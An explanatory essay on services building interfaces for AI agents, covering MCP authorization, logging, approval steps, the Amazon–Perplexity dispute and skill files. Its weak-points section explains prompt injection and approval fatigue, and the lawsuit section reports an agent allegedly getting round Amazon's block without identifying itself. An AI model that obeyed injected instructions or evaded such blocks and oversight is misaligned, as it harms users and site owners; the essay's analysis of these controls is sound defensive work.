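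*On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) reports that AI agents co-authored 35.5 percent of the recorded changes to plugins for Claude Code. Developers of those plugins are unusually likely to use Claude, so this share is probably not typical of other software.

### Salesforce and Zapier

Salesforce said it built Headless 360 because agents call APIs and tools instead of opening a browser. VentureBeat's *Salesforce launches Headless 360 to turn its entire platform into infrastructure* describes a more pressing motive. Businesses had begun to ask whether they would still need customer-record software with a screen once agents could do the work. If they didn't, Salesforce might lose the customers who pay for its screens. By opening its product to agents, the company could keep selling what lies behind the screens, including the records, the approval rules and the permissions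 that control who can see what.

Salesforce says the plan is working. Chief executive Marc Benioff told investors in August 2026 that agents' use of its software through MCP and typed commands had risen sixfold, according to *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026). As with the ChatGPT figure, it is hard to tell how much use that represents without the starting number.

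Salesforce also gives other companies a reason to build for agents. Its marketplace offers more than 1,000 agents, tools and MCP servers, many of them from partners, alongside thousands of ordinary apps. Salesforce says that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, cut its average sales cycle from four months to three weeks after joining the marketplace. Salesforce's announcement does not compare Notion with similar companies that stayed out, so other changes may explain some of the gain. A $50 million fund supports developers who build for the platform.

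Zapier, by contrast, opens other companies' products to agents. It has spent more than a decade dividing business software into single actions, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet, which customers can link together without writing code. These actions suit agents well, according to Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents*, and agents can now create and run the sequences themselves. Zapier therefore had much less to rebuild than a company whose product could be used only through screens. Agents may also now use the connections to Zapier that companies set up so that people could automate their work.

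Zapier's chief executive, Wade Foster, expects agents to become the main users of software, though he doesn't expect people to stop using it. Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, goes further and says that "all software has to be available in a headless fashion". Both have an interest in saying this because they sell software to businesses that use agents, but their competitors hear the same prediction and may act on it.

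### How adoption can feed on itself

Agents give owners a reason to adapt their services, and adapted services may in turn attract more people to agents. For teapot shops, the feedback loop would work like this:

1. Some shoppers ask agents to buy teapots, so agents begin to bring customers.
2. Agents find some shops easier to use than others. Shops that want the agents' business add tools and better product data.
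3. As more shops adapt, agents finish more purchases, and do so faster and at lower cost.
4. More shoppers decide that an agent is worth using, which gives the remaining shops a stronger reason to adapt.

A small calculation shows how the pressure grows. Suppose ten equally popular shops sell 1,000 teapots a month between them. Suppose also that agents buy only from adapted shops and divide their purchases equally among them. One shop's monthly sales would be:

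| Share of teapots bought by agents | It alone has adapted | All ten have adapted | It alone has not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | 100 | 95 |
| 20% | 280 | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 550 | 100 | 50 |

The first shop to adapt gains a lot. Once all ten have adapted, each sells 100 teapots again but also has an interface to maintain. No shop can drop its interface alone without losing sales, even if all ten would prefer to save the money. The table exaggerates the pressure to adapt, because real agents can also buy through ordinary pages. The better they get at using screens, the less a shop loses by not adapting.

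The experiments on agent interfaces support the claim that adapted services make agents more useful, at least by making them faster and cheaper. There is less evidence that agents bring customers. In *Goldman Sachs Global Institute co-head*, a commentary in Fortune, Lee (2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare as saying in June that bots had overtaken people in online traffic. But many bots are crawlers that never buy anything, and neither OpenAI nor Shopify has published sales figures for the new shop tools. The rise in ChatGPT's tool calls fits the loop, but OpenAI's changes to the product could also have caused it.

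AI could speed up the loop by writing the adapters, which would reduce the work of adapting for each new shop. Companies can also adapt models to the tools by training them on existing interfaces, so there is reason to adjust each side to the other. In the desktop experiment, though, such training did not improve performance on new tasks.

### Search engines and roads

Site owners did something similar for search engines. They learned which pages Google placed near the top of its results and changed their own pages to match, a practice called search engine optimisation. Google didn't have to order anyone to do this, because sites that ignored their ranking lost visitors. Lee argues that owners are now starting to compete for agents in the same way. NLWeb reuses the labels that owners added to their pages for search engines.

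Someone using a search engine still looks at the results, opens a page and can leave it. An agent may compare shops and fill the basket before the shopper has seen any of them, so a shop gains more by adapting to agents than it did by adapting to search engines. But a restaurant that names itself "Thai Food Near Me" becomes easier to find without serving better food. If shops similarly learn to write tool descriptions that attract agents but mislead them, agents will become less useful as more shops adapt, which would weaken the loop.

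Axios likens today's agents to self-driving cars that have to cope with traffic lights and signs made for people. Lee compares the change to the multilane highways, new parking facilities and suburbs that mass-produced cars led to. As a recent physical example, Lee describes how workers cut openings in the walls of a Walmart store so that staff could load delivery drones from the sales floor.

People's choices can limit the choices available later, as happened with cars. Families first bought cars because they were useful on the roads of the time. As more did so, shops and employers could move to places that were hard to reach on foot, and people who had managed without a car began to need one. But governments also paid for highways and could force landowners to sell, and many American cities required builders to provide parking. Agent interfaces have so far spread without that kind of compulsion.

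Roads also took up space that people had used for other things. Lee says parking takes up about 22 percent of the land in cities of more than a million people, although that share probably holds only for the centres of American cities. But a website's owner can add an MCP server and keep the web page, so the road comparison fits best where a company stops maintaining the human interface because most of its users are agents.

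### How voluntary the work is

None of these builders acted on a government's order, so all the work described so far counts as voluntary legibility, though only some of the owners considered the matter and agreed.

A hobbyist who publishes a server for fun is the clearest case of free choice, because they would lose nothing by not publishing it. Salesforce also chose deliberately, apparently about a year before MCP existed. By the time of the launch, though, it also had to answer doubts about whether customers would keep paying for its screens.

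The teapot shops have less freedom. A shop that sells 100 teapots a month loses 5 sales by staying out when agents buy 5 percent of the teapots, and 50 when they buy half. Nobody orders the owner to adapt, but refusing loses the shop more sales as competitors adapt and customers start using agents. Lee expects this pressure to increase because agents, unlike people, don't get used to shopping in one place.

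Other owners got agent interfaces without choosing them. Wix and Shopify, for example, added them to their customers' sites by default. The platforms did this for their own commercial reasons, and many of their customers may not know about it. A plug-in can also add an agent interface when someone installs it for another purpose and keeps the default settings.

Outsiders can also open a service to agents before its owner does. Stein recounts that on 5 December 2024, ten days after Anthropic published MCP, somebody put an unofficial server for Google Calendar on GitHub. Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools months later. Google presumably let other programs reach its users' calendars through its API, but it had not built this server.

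An owner's consent also doesn't cover everyone whose information is in the records. For example, a business that uses Salesforce can give agents access to a record saying that its account manager is friends with a customer's finance chief. The finance chief has no say in this and may never find out.

The work is therefore better described as unforced than as chosen. On ordinary websites, platform defaults probably account for most of the new interfaces, because one company can add them to a huge number of sites at once. In business software, deliberate decisions seem to matter more, since companies' official servers receive most of the downloads, but competition influences many of those decisions. Shopkeepers are unlikely to resist a change that nobody has told them about, unlike Scott's villagers, who resisted land surveyors because they could see them coming.

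### How hard it would be to undo

An agent interface is easiest to remove while it is new and few people use it. The owner can switch it off, and people can go on using the ordinary page. A platform that spread agent interfaces quickly by turning them on by default could also withdraw them quickly, because it can switch them off for all its customers at once.

Owners already often change or remove their servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that among the registry's servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6 percent had done so silently. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 web-based servers from the registry in October 2026 and again a month later. The number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119. Failures at a single hosting address accounted for 47 of the 119, and some of the servers may have come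 back since.

Undoing the work becomes harder once other software depends on it. Four months after the July release of MCP, Wang and colleagues could tell which versions 549 of the 1,000 servers supported, and 400 of these showed support only for older versions. Of 422 servers that showed support only for older versions in October and whose supported versions were still clear in November, 27 had added the new one. At that rate, it would take more than ten months for half of the remaining servers to add it. Sixteen of the 27 belonged to one internet domain, and excluding that domain raises the estimate to about two years. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers of AI applications to keep supporting the older versions. If the maintainers withdrew the protocol, much of the software that uses it would probably continue to do so.

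Customers can also make an interface harder to remove. In the teapot example, if agents buy half the teapots, a shop that switches off its interface loses half its sales unless its competitors switch theirs off too. A law or an agreement between the shops could solve this, but it would have to cover nearly all of them, and they would have to trust each other to comply.

The hardest case is a company that has stopped having people do the work. Salesforce has kept its screens, and Lee expects human and machine versions of software to exist side by side in the early years. But if agents update nearly all of the customer cases at a company that uses Salesforce, the company may cut the staff who used to do it, and those who remain may get out of practice. The company could go back to the screens in a day if they still existed, but it might need months to hire and train people who know which cases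 deserve a second look. Some researchers fear that many such sensible steps could add up to a gradual loss of human control.

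## How owners limit, watch and refuse agents

A company that opens its software to agents can still limit what they do and keep a record of it. This is easy to miss because people use "machine-readable" to mean three different things: that an agent can understand a service, that it has permission to use it, and that it can use it without the owner noticing. In the library example, any assistant can read the description of `reserve_book`, but the library can accept reservations only from members' assistants and log each one. Amazon, by contrast, has pages that shopping agents can understand, but it bans some of them from the site and cannot always tell an agent from a customer.

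Even with services it can read, an AI system whose aims the owners would oppose would therefore still need permission or a way to act without it. It would also have to go unnoticed long enough to have a significant effect.

### How an agent gets permission

The library might let anyone search its catalogue but require permission for reservations. It can choose because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization, the process of deciding what a program may do, optional (*Authorization*, 2026). A web-based server that does require permission should follow OAuth, a standard that already lets people give one app limited access to their account with another.

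Suppose the member's assistant calls `reserve_book` for the first time. The library's server refuses and explains what is missing:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://library.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         scope="reservations:write"
```

The assistant then gets permission as follows:

1. Finding the login system. The client reads the document at the address in the reply. It names the authorization server, the system that checks who people are and grants permissions. The library may run this system itself or use another company's.
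2. Identifying the assistant. The client gives the authorization server a web address where the assistant's maker describes the application.
3. Consent. The client opens a browser. The member signs in there and agrees that the assistant may make reservations.
4. Access token. The authorization server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. This is a string of characters that works like a visitor's pass, and has nothing to do with the tokens in which models read and write.
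5. Use. The client attaches the access token to every request, and the library's server checks it each time.

The `reservations:write` in the first reply is a scope, a named permission. An access token with only this scope would let the assistant reserve books but not change the member's address. If the assistant later tries to change the address, the server refuses again and returns the name of the missing scope. The client then sends the member back to the browser to approve that scope. The client requests all its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose any. Permissions therefore tend to build up, and an assistant that changed an address once may still be able to do so months later.

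An access token also works at only one service. The client must name the server it wants to use, and that server must reject any access token issued for a different server. For example, the library could not use the member's access token to open her email.

A server must reject an expired access token, but the authorization server may also give the client a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the member again. The permission may therefore last for months even if each access token lasts only an hour. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that refresh tokens are more useful with agents because agents can keep working long after the user's last instruction.

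To withdraw permission, the member would typically remove the assistant in her account settings, and the authorization server would stop issuing access tokens to it. But if the library's server checks only that a token is genuine and has not expired, the assistant can keep using its last one until it expires. It could go on making reservations for up to an hour after she withdrew permission if tokens last one hour, or for up to a month if they last 30 days.

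The July 2026 version of MCP made six changes to these steps. Tabata points out that companies had used the same methods in other software for years. Two changes help stop a client from confusing one organisation's permissions with another's. A client must now check which authorization server sent a reply, if the reply names its sender, and it must not reuse its own credentials at a different authorization server. The other four clarify how a client finds the right authorization server, declares whether it is a web or desktop application, requests refresh tokens, and keeps its earlier scopes when it asks for more.

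### What the owner can see

Once the assistant has its access token, its request to the library looks like this, slightly shortened:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: library.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci…
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: reserve_book

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":3,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"reserve_book",
 "arguments":{"book_id":"bk_4471","branch":"Central"},
 "_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
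 {"name":"reading-assistant","version":"1.0"}}}}
```

A computer-use agent could make the same reservation by clicking through the library's website. The library would have some record of that too, but a less useful one:

| What the library wants to know | From clicks on the website | From the MCP call |
|---|---|---|
| What the visitor did | Staff work it out from the pages and forms | The name of the tool |
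| Which book and branch | The fields of the form | The inputs |
| Whose account it was | The member's sign-in | The access token |
| Whether an agent did it | Only if the agent identifies itself | Yes, with the name the application gives itself |
| Why | No record | No record |

The difference is larger in a desktop program, where a click is only a position on the screen and may leave no record. With an interface built for agents, the library's staff can count the reservations that agents make, notice an assistant that reserves 300 books in a night, and cut off that assistant without affecting the others.

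The July version made such checks easier by adding `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` lines to the request's header. According to Model Context Protocol, a gateway (a program that checks traffic before it reaches the server) can now allow, count or limit calls by reading these lines, without opening the message. The library could let every assistant search but accept only 50 agent reservations an hour.

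The application supplies its own name in these records, so the name alone doesn't prove who made the software. The library also doesn't see what the member asked for or how the model interpreted it. And the log can be too long for people to read in full. Resend, the email service, received a million MCP calls in a month. At ten seconds each, reading them would take about 2,800 hours, the monthly working time of 17 people. In practice, software has to read most of the log, and people see only what the software picks out.

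Each owner also sees only its own part of an agent's work. The library can see that an assistant reserved a book, but not that the assistant read the member's diary beforehand and sent three emails afterwards. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March post about tool labels, notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one server. Only the application that runs the agent can record the whole session.

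### How often a person has to agree

Unlike a log, which records what an agent has done, an approval step can stop the agent before it acts. In the library example, the library required the member's agreement. The assistant's developer could also have made the assistant ask her before every call. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that applications clearly show users which tools the model can use, but it doesn't require any particular way of involving users.

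*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examines what developers do in practice, based on the code of 1,723 applications that use MCP servers. The applications came from GitHub projects with at least ten stars. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to classify each application's controls from its most relevant files. Excluding cases where the model was uncertain, its labels matched theirs 98.3 percent of the time for 50 applications they had classified by hand, and 96.5 percent of the time in a later check of 30 more.

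| Control | How it works | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The application records connections, tool calls or errors | 90.8% |
| On/off list | The user decides in advance which servers or tools the model may use | 77.2% |
| Approval step | The application waits for the user to allow or refuse a call | 37.2% |

In the other 62.8 percent of applications, the model could run any enabled tool without anyone's approval. The most common combination was logging and an on/off list with no approval step, found in 40.0 percent of applications. Another 32.3 percent had all three controls, 16.4 percent only kept logs, and 3.5 percent had no controls.

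These figures count each application once, whether it has a few dozen users or a million, and the study covers only software whose code is public. Nearly a third of the applications were tools for developers or components that manage servers, some of which may rely on another program to ask the user. But an approval step doesn't mean that a person considers every call. The application 5ire lets its user allow a tool once, never or always, and a user who chooses "always" isn't asked again.

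Servers can make up for some of this by asking the user questions, as the library did. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to have its tools tell users the cost of a new project before creating it, and ask before running a query that would delete data. The company that knows which actions are dangerous then decides when to ask, but this works only if the application can pass the questions on to its user. Ball expects a misaligned system to keep running into procedures with human oversight, but in these applications it would meet them only where a developer or an owner had built them.

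### Weak points

Approval steps become less effective the more often they appear. If an agent does ten tasks a day, makes 20 tool calls for each, and asks before every call, its user gets 200 questions a day. Answering them takes about 17 minutes at five seconds each. Because nearly all the calls are harmless, the user will probably stop reading and click "allow" every time. An agent that asks only before it pays, deletes or sends something might ask five questions a day, which a person could consider carefully. But then someone has to decide correctly in advance which tools are dangerous.

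Another weakness is that the model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, and the web pages and emails that tools return in one context. Outsiders write much of what the tools return, and if it contains instructions, the model may follow them as though they came from the user. This problem is known as prompt injection. Majeed and colleagues consider the risk greatest in the fifth of applications with neither an on/off list nor an approval step, because the user cannot step in.

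Combining tools increases the risk. A tool that reads private files and a tool that sends messages may each be safe enough alone, but a model that has both in the same session and follows the wrong instructions could send private information to a stranger. Model Context Protocol quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggests labelling tools by whether they read private data, bring in outside text or can send data out. Once a session contains text from an untrusted source, the application would block any action that could send data out, or require a person to approve it. This would spare users most requests for approval, but it relies on tools being labelled honestly.

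Kraishan found that many servers silently change what they advertise, so a user who has permanently allowed a tool may later be allowing something different.

Permissions are often broader than a task requires, partly because of how clients request them. If the library's server doesn't name the scope a call needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. In the specification, this list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a developer in a hurry can put every scope on it. Members would then see one long request, and most would approve it to get their book.

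In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, on gaps that developers must close before anyone can safely rely on the protocol where security is critical. The gaps include weak access controls, poor approval procedures, limited logging and faults in how software issues and retires access tokens, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. The protocol's July version tightened some of the rules for access tokens, but it couldn't make developers add approval steps, because the protocol only governs messages between programs and, according to its specification, cannot enforce consent.

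### Asking, identifying and charging

An owner can refuse an agent that uses MCP by rejecting its access token. But agents can also visit the ordinary website, where owners have had to rely on other methods.

The oldest control is robots.txt, which a crawler's operator can choose to ignore. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, standardised the file in 2022 and stated that its rules are not a form of access authorization. It is also unclear whether the rules should apply to an agent that opens a page at its user's request. Google, for example, tells site owners that its programs generally ignore robots.txt in that case.

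To enforce a ban, the owner must recognise the visitor. Browsers and crawlers normally send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but anyone can send a false one. In 2025 engineers at Cloudflare and other companies began developing a more reliable method called Web Bot Auth. The operator of a bot publishes one digital key and uses a matching secret key to sign the bot's requests. A website can check the signature and be confident that the request came from that operator, though the signature doesn't show that the bot will behave well. An operator who wants to hide its bot won't sign the requests, so the method helps owners admit known agents more than it helps them find unknown ones.

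Network companies can also refuse visitors on an owner's behalf. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on websites new to its network, unless the owner allowed them. It also began a trial that let owners charge crawlers for each page. A crawler that requests a page receives a price and can agree to pay or leave. As with Wix and Shopify, one company's default setting affected many sites, but this one kept machines out. Cloudflare also offers a switch that adds tools for agents, so an owner could block crawlers that collect text for training and still admit agents that might buy something.

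### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A lawsuit over Comet, the browser made by the AI company Perplexity, concerned whether an owner can use the law to keep agents out. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its shop. The Assistant accessed the shop anyway, without a user-agent string identifying it as an agent.

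According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier to block Perplexity's Comet Assistant on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity got round it within 24 hours with a new version of Comet. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop at once and accused it of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November.

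The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar law in California. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's shop while the case continued, but an appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser would. Comet's Assistant takes screenshots of these pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and the court held that this means a person. It reasoned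 that the Assistant is a tool, so the shopper is the one accessing Amazon's computers.

The judges were also wary of ruling the other way because the hacking law is mainly a criminal law, and if Perplexity had broken it, shoppers who used the Assistant might have been guilty of helping it. The court found only weak evidence that the Assistant would harm Amazon by choosing worse products or creating security risks.

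Smith stresses that the ruling does not create a new legal regime for AI agents and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. A case might end differently if the company had more control over its agent. Rijo (2026) writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers can't rely on the hacking laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine, but they can still set rules in their terms of service.

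MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court left its decision in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The judges decided the question of access only on the evidence they had, so it may reopen if Amazon can show that they had the facts wrong.

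Amazon had by then also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use these details without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, so it has a commercial reason to refuse them as well as a security one, and it sells its own AI agents.

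An owner can sometimes keep out an agent that uses the human interface. Amazon could detect Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent had not announced itself. But Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to block Comet, and the town library could not afford that much staff time. The contract argument also has a practical drawback, because the customers are the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms. The surest way to enforce those terms may be to act against people Amazon wants to keep as customers.

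Owners therefore have the most control over agents that use the interfaces built for agents. The library can cancel an access token, limit a tool to 50 calls an hour or switch the tool off, but an agent that works in a member's browser, signed in as her, looks much like the member. As agents get better at using screens, more of them will be able to work through the browser if an owner makes the agent interface too restrictive. Owners who want to watch agents therefore have a reason to make the agent interface good enough that agent developers choose it.

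## What know-how the new interfaces capture and what they miss

Even an agent with every permission a service can grant learns only what the interface includes. If a small restaurant opened its booking system to agents, the result might resemble the tool that Resy, a booking service owned by American Express, offers inside Claude. According to American Express' *Find Resy Restaurants in Claude*, the tool looks up free times for a given restaurant, date and party size, and the diner then books in Resy's app or website. Strider Labs, an outside developer, offers an unofficial server for Resy's rival OpenTable that also lets an agent make the booking.

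An agent that books a table for four might leave this record:

```json
{
  "date": "2026-12-11",
  "time": "19:30",
  "party_size": 4,
  "table": 6,
  "notes": "Birthday. One guest is allergic to nuts."
}
```

The staff know much more about the same evening:

| What the staff know | Why the system lacks it | How an agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| One regular must not sit by the door, because she feels the draught | Nobody has recorded it | Somebody types it in |
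| The owner keeps table 4 free for friends until eight | The owner hides it from the booking system | Permission or a leak |
| The kitchen is about to fall behind | The chef can tell, but can't fully say how | Practice, or training on many examples |

Unrecorded facts are the easiest to add, and restaurants have been adding them for years. In Chicago magazine's *Restaurant VIP Lists*, a restaurateur says staff used to keep notes about guests in a binder or in their heads. OpenTable can now automatically tag guests for habits such as lingering after the bill arrives, according to Chowhound's *Here's How One Restaurant Reservation-Making App Is Quietly Tracking Your Dining Behavior*. Restaurants have a commercial reason to keep such records. OpenTable's *How restaurants can use guest profiles to deliver exceptional service* describes a London manager who used guest notes to win a booking worth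 over £1,000. But the restaurant's staff see these profiles and a diner's agent normally doesn't, so the owner may withhold a fact from the agent even after it moves from the host's head into a database.

The chef's sense of timing is only partly a matter of skill. The till could record how many orders arrived in the last ten minutes, and a model trained on a year of those records might predict delays quite well without data on what the chef notices. It would do worse on a night when two cooks had quarrelled, because the till wouldn't show that.

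### Ordering a meal without knowing how to cook

A diner's agent needs almost none of this knowledge. It sends a date and a party size, and the cooks make dinner. Similarly, a company can order chips from TSMC without its engineers' collective know-how. An interface can therefore make tacit knowledge unnecessary for some purposes without capturing any of it. This works only while someone with the know-how is able and willing to use it.

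If the restaurant closes, the agent can book another one, because many people can cook and other restaurants accept the same date and party size. The most advanced chips have few other suppliers. Anyone who wanted to replace TSMC would have to rebuild its know-how, and a complete order history would list the chips the plant had made but show hardly anything about how to make them.

Now suppose the restaurant stays open but its oven fails at eight o'clock. The booking system will keep offering tables until somebody stops it. The cooks know which dishes they can move to the grill, and the host knows which guests won't mind the change. An agent could order a repair through another interface, which would fix a common fault. If no repair firm has seen the fault before, the people who use the oven every day may be the best hope of fixing it.

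Forcing people to cooperate is harder than paying them. The owner can decline a booking, and cooks working under threat could slow down and blame the oven. Somebody who doesn't know the work would struggle to tell whether they were lying. Workers can also nearly stop a business by "working to rule", which means following every written rule to the letter, because the rules leave out much of what workers normally do. Horning's essay on Scott and AI, *The slovenly wilderness*, quotes Scott's view that no kind of production can be "made to work by formulas alone". The history of forced labour shows that threats do get work out of skilled people, but whoever makes the threats usually needs overseers who understand the job.

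### Files that try to write know-how down

Some owners try to give agents the know-how itself. Programmers do this with AGENTS.md, a text file that they put in a software project's main folder. A short one might look like this:

```markdown
# AGENTS.md

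## Tests
- The full test suite takes over 20 minutes.
  Run only the tests for the files you changed.

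## Style
- Use single quotes and no semicolons.
```

A coding agent reads the file into its context when it starts work. The format has no required headings, and its website, AGENTS.md, advises programmers to include "anything you'd tell a new teammate". A large project can have a file in each folder. The file nearest to the code the agent is editing takes precedence over the others, and the user's instructions override every file. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, according to the website.

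A skill file covers a kind of job instead of a project. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, and the folder can also hold scripts, templates and longer documents. The restaurant might write this one for an agent that manages its tables:

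```markdown
---
name: seating-plan
description: Assigns tables for the evening. Use when taking or moving a booking.
---

1. Check the guest's notes. Tables 1 and 2 are by the door and draughty.
2. Never seat two parties of six or more within 20 minutes of each other.
3. If the kitchen is running late, stop taking walk-ins and ask the chef.
```

The format requires only the name and the description. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out how an agent loads the rest in stages:

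1. At the start, the agent reads the name and description of every skill it has, at about 100 tokens each.
2. When a task seems to match a description, it reads that skill's full instructions, which should be under 5,000 tokens.
3. It opens the other files in the folder only if it needs them.

An agent with 40 skills therefore starts with about 4,000 tokens of descriptions instead of as many as 200,000 tokens of instructions.

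The three rules for the restaurant capture different amounts of know-how. The rule about draughty tables is a plain fact, and the agent can apply it as well as the host can. The 20-minute rule is a crude substitute for the chef's judgement and will sometimes turn away guests the kitchen could have served. Under the last rule, the agent has to check with the chef.

Once a company writes know-how into skill files, that know-how is no longer tacit, and the company can protect it at most by keeping the files secret. A rival who wants the chef's unwritten skill has to hire the chef or spend years training someone, but could copy a file in a second after getting hold of it.

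### What the files achieve

Several studies have tested whether agents do better with such files. The answer depends largely on what the agent was missing. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave four models tasks that depended on made-up rules no model could guess, such as an invented way to calculate a checksum. It also tested them on exact figures from 18 real skill files based on research papers, and on ordinary programming and data tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used files in which people with experience of a field had described how to do a whole class of job. Its 87 tasks ranged from finance to cybersecurity, and it tested 18 combinations of model and agent software. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) gave two coding agents real programming tasks with and without the project's AGENTS.md.

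| What the file contained | Study | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented rule | Sha and colleagues | 0% | 72–100% |
| Figures from a research paper | Sha and colleagues | 0% | 61–78% |
| A procedure for a class of job | Li and colleagues | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| AGENTS.md, for Claude Code | Khatri | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| AGENTS.md, for Codex | Khatri | 58.8% | 56.9% |
| Advice on ordinary tasks, for Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sha and colleagues | 87% | 83% |

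The skill files helped most when they contained a fact the model could not have known. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) gives an example. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, renamed its command-line program from `huggingface-cli` to `hf`, and agents kept typing the old name until a skill file supplied the new one. On the ordinary tasks, by contrast, skill files lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score, and deliberately irrelevant files lowered it almost as much, so the extra text itself was probably the cause.

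Written procedures raised agents' success rates by 16.6 percentage points on average. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller in software engineering, at 11.6, perhaps because models learn more about programming in training. Li and colleagues excluded tasks on which the procedures made no measurable difference, so the gain on a random sample of jobs would probably be smaller.

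AGENTS.md made no clear difference to success. In the failures that came closest to passing, Khatri found that the agents lacked skill, not information about the project. In one task, the program needed to renew a login before it expired. The agent wrote code that waited for the login to fail and then tried again, a mistake the project's file would not have corrected. Khatri used at most 17 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect. But Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found a similar result with four agents on 138 tasks. Files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4 percent on average, which could be chance, and files written by AI lowered it slightly. Both kinds raised costs by roughly 20 percent on average, because the agents followed them and did more testing and searching.

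Following a file's instructions can still help. One of Khatri's projects had a file that warned about its slow test suite, the kind of thing a colleague would mention on the first day. With the warning in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter sooner. The project had only five tasks, so this result is suggestive at best.

A procedure that helps one agent can hurt another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested the same skill files with nine combinations of model and agent software. On 32 of 87 tasks, the files helped some combinations and harmed others. On an exam-scheduling task, a DeepSeek model succeeded in all three attempts without the files, once by gradually improving a rough timetable. The files recommended a more exact mathematical method, and with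 them the model ran out of time on all three attempts. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same files. In one run its exact method also failed, and it switched to a simpler one. The files did not teach agents when to abandon the recommended method. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) lists following a skill too rigidly among the main causes of failure.

The agent also has to find the right file. Sha and colleagues let their models search a library that contained the 18 research files, but the search looked only at titles, and the models still scored zero. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and fell further when the useful skills were mixed with irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. Better search should reduce this problem, but it would not help an agent whose restaurant had never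 written down the rule about the draught.

### Whether the rest can ever be captured

People disagree about whether agents will eventually acquire the know-how that files leave out. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that they will never acquire all of it. In the essay's example, a local business owner asks a bank manager for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and his past behavior, but she experiences these cues as one impression and could not list them.

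According to the institute, training a model on recordings of such meetings would not be enough, because somebody has to choose what to record, and making that choice already uses the judgement the model is supposed to learn. The data might include the transcript and whether the owner repaid the loan, for example, but leave out the handshake. The manager also has her reputation at stake and must balance the bank's interests against her relationship with a neighbour. The institute doubts that any single score could represent these concerns.

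Its other main argument is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research in the late 1970s suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. On this view, no database could have contained that demand beforehand.

The Cosmos Institute concedes that people once made the same kind of argument about driving. Polanyi himself used a driver's skill as an example of something theory could not replace, and cars now drive themselves. The institute argues that driving is different because it mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas the manager interprets what people mean. One reader replied that, over the past ten years, people who named a skill AI would fail to master have often been proved wrong.

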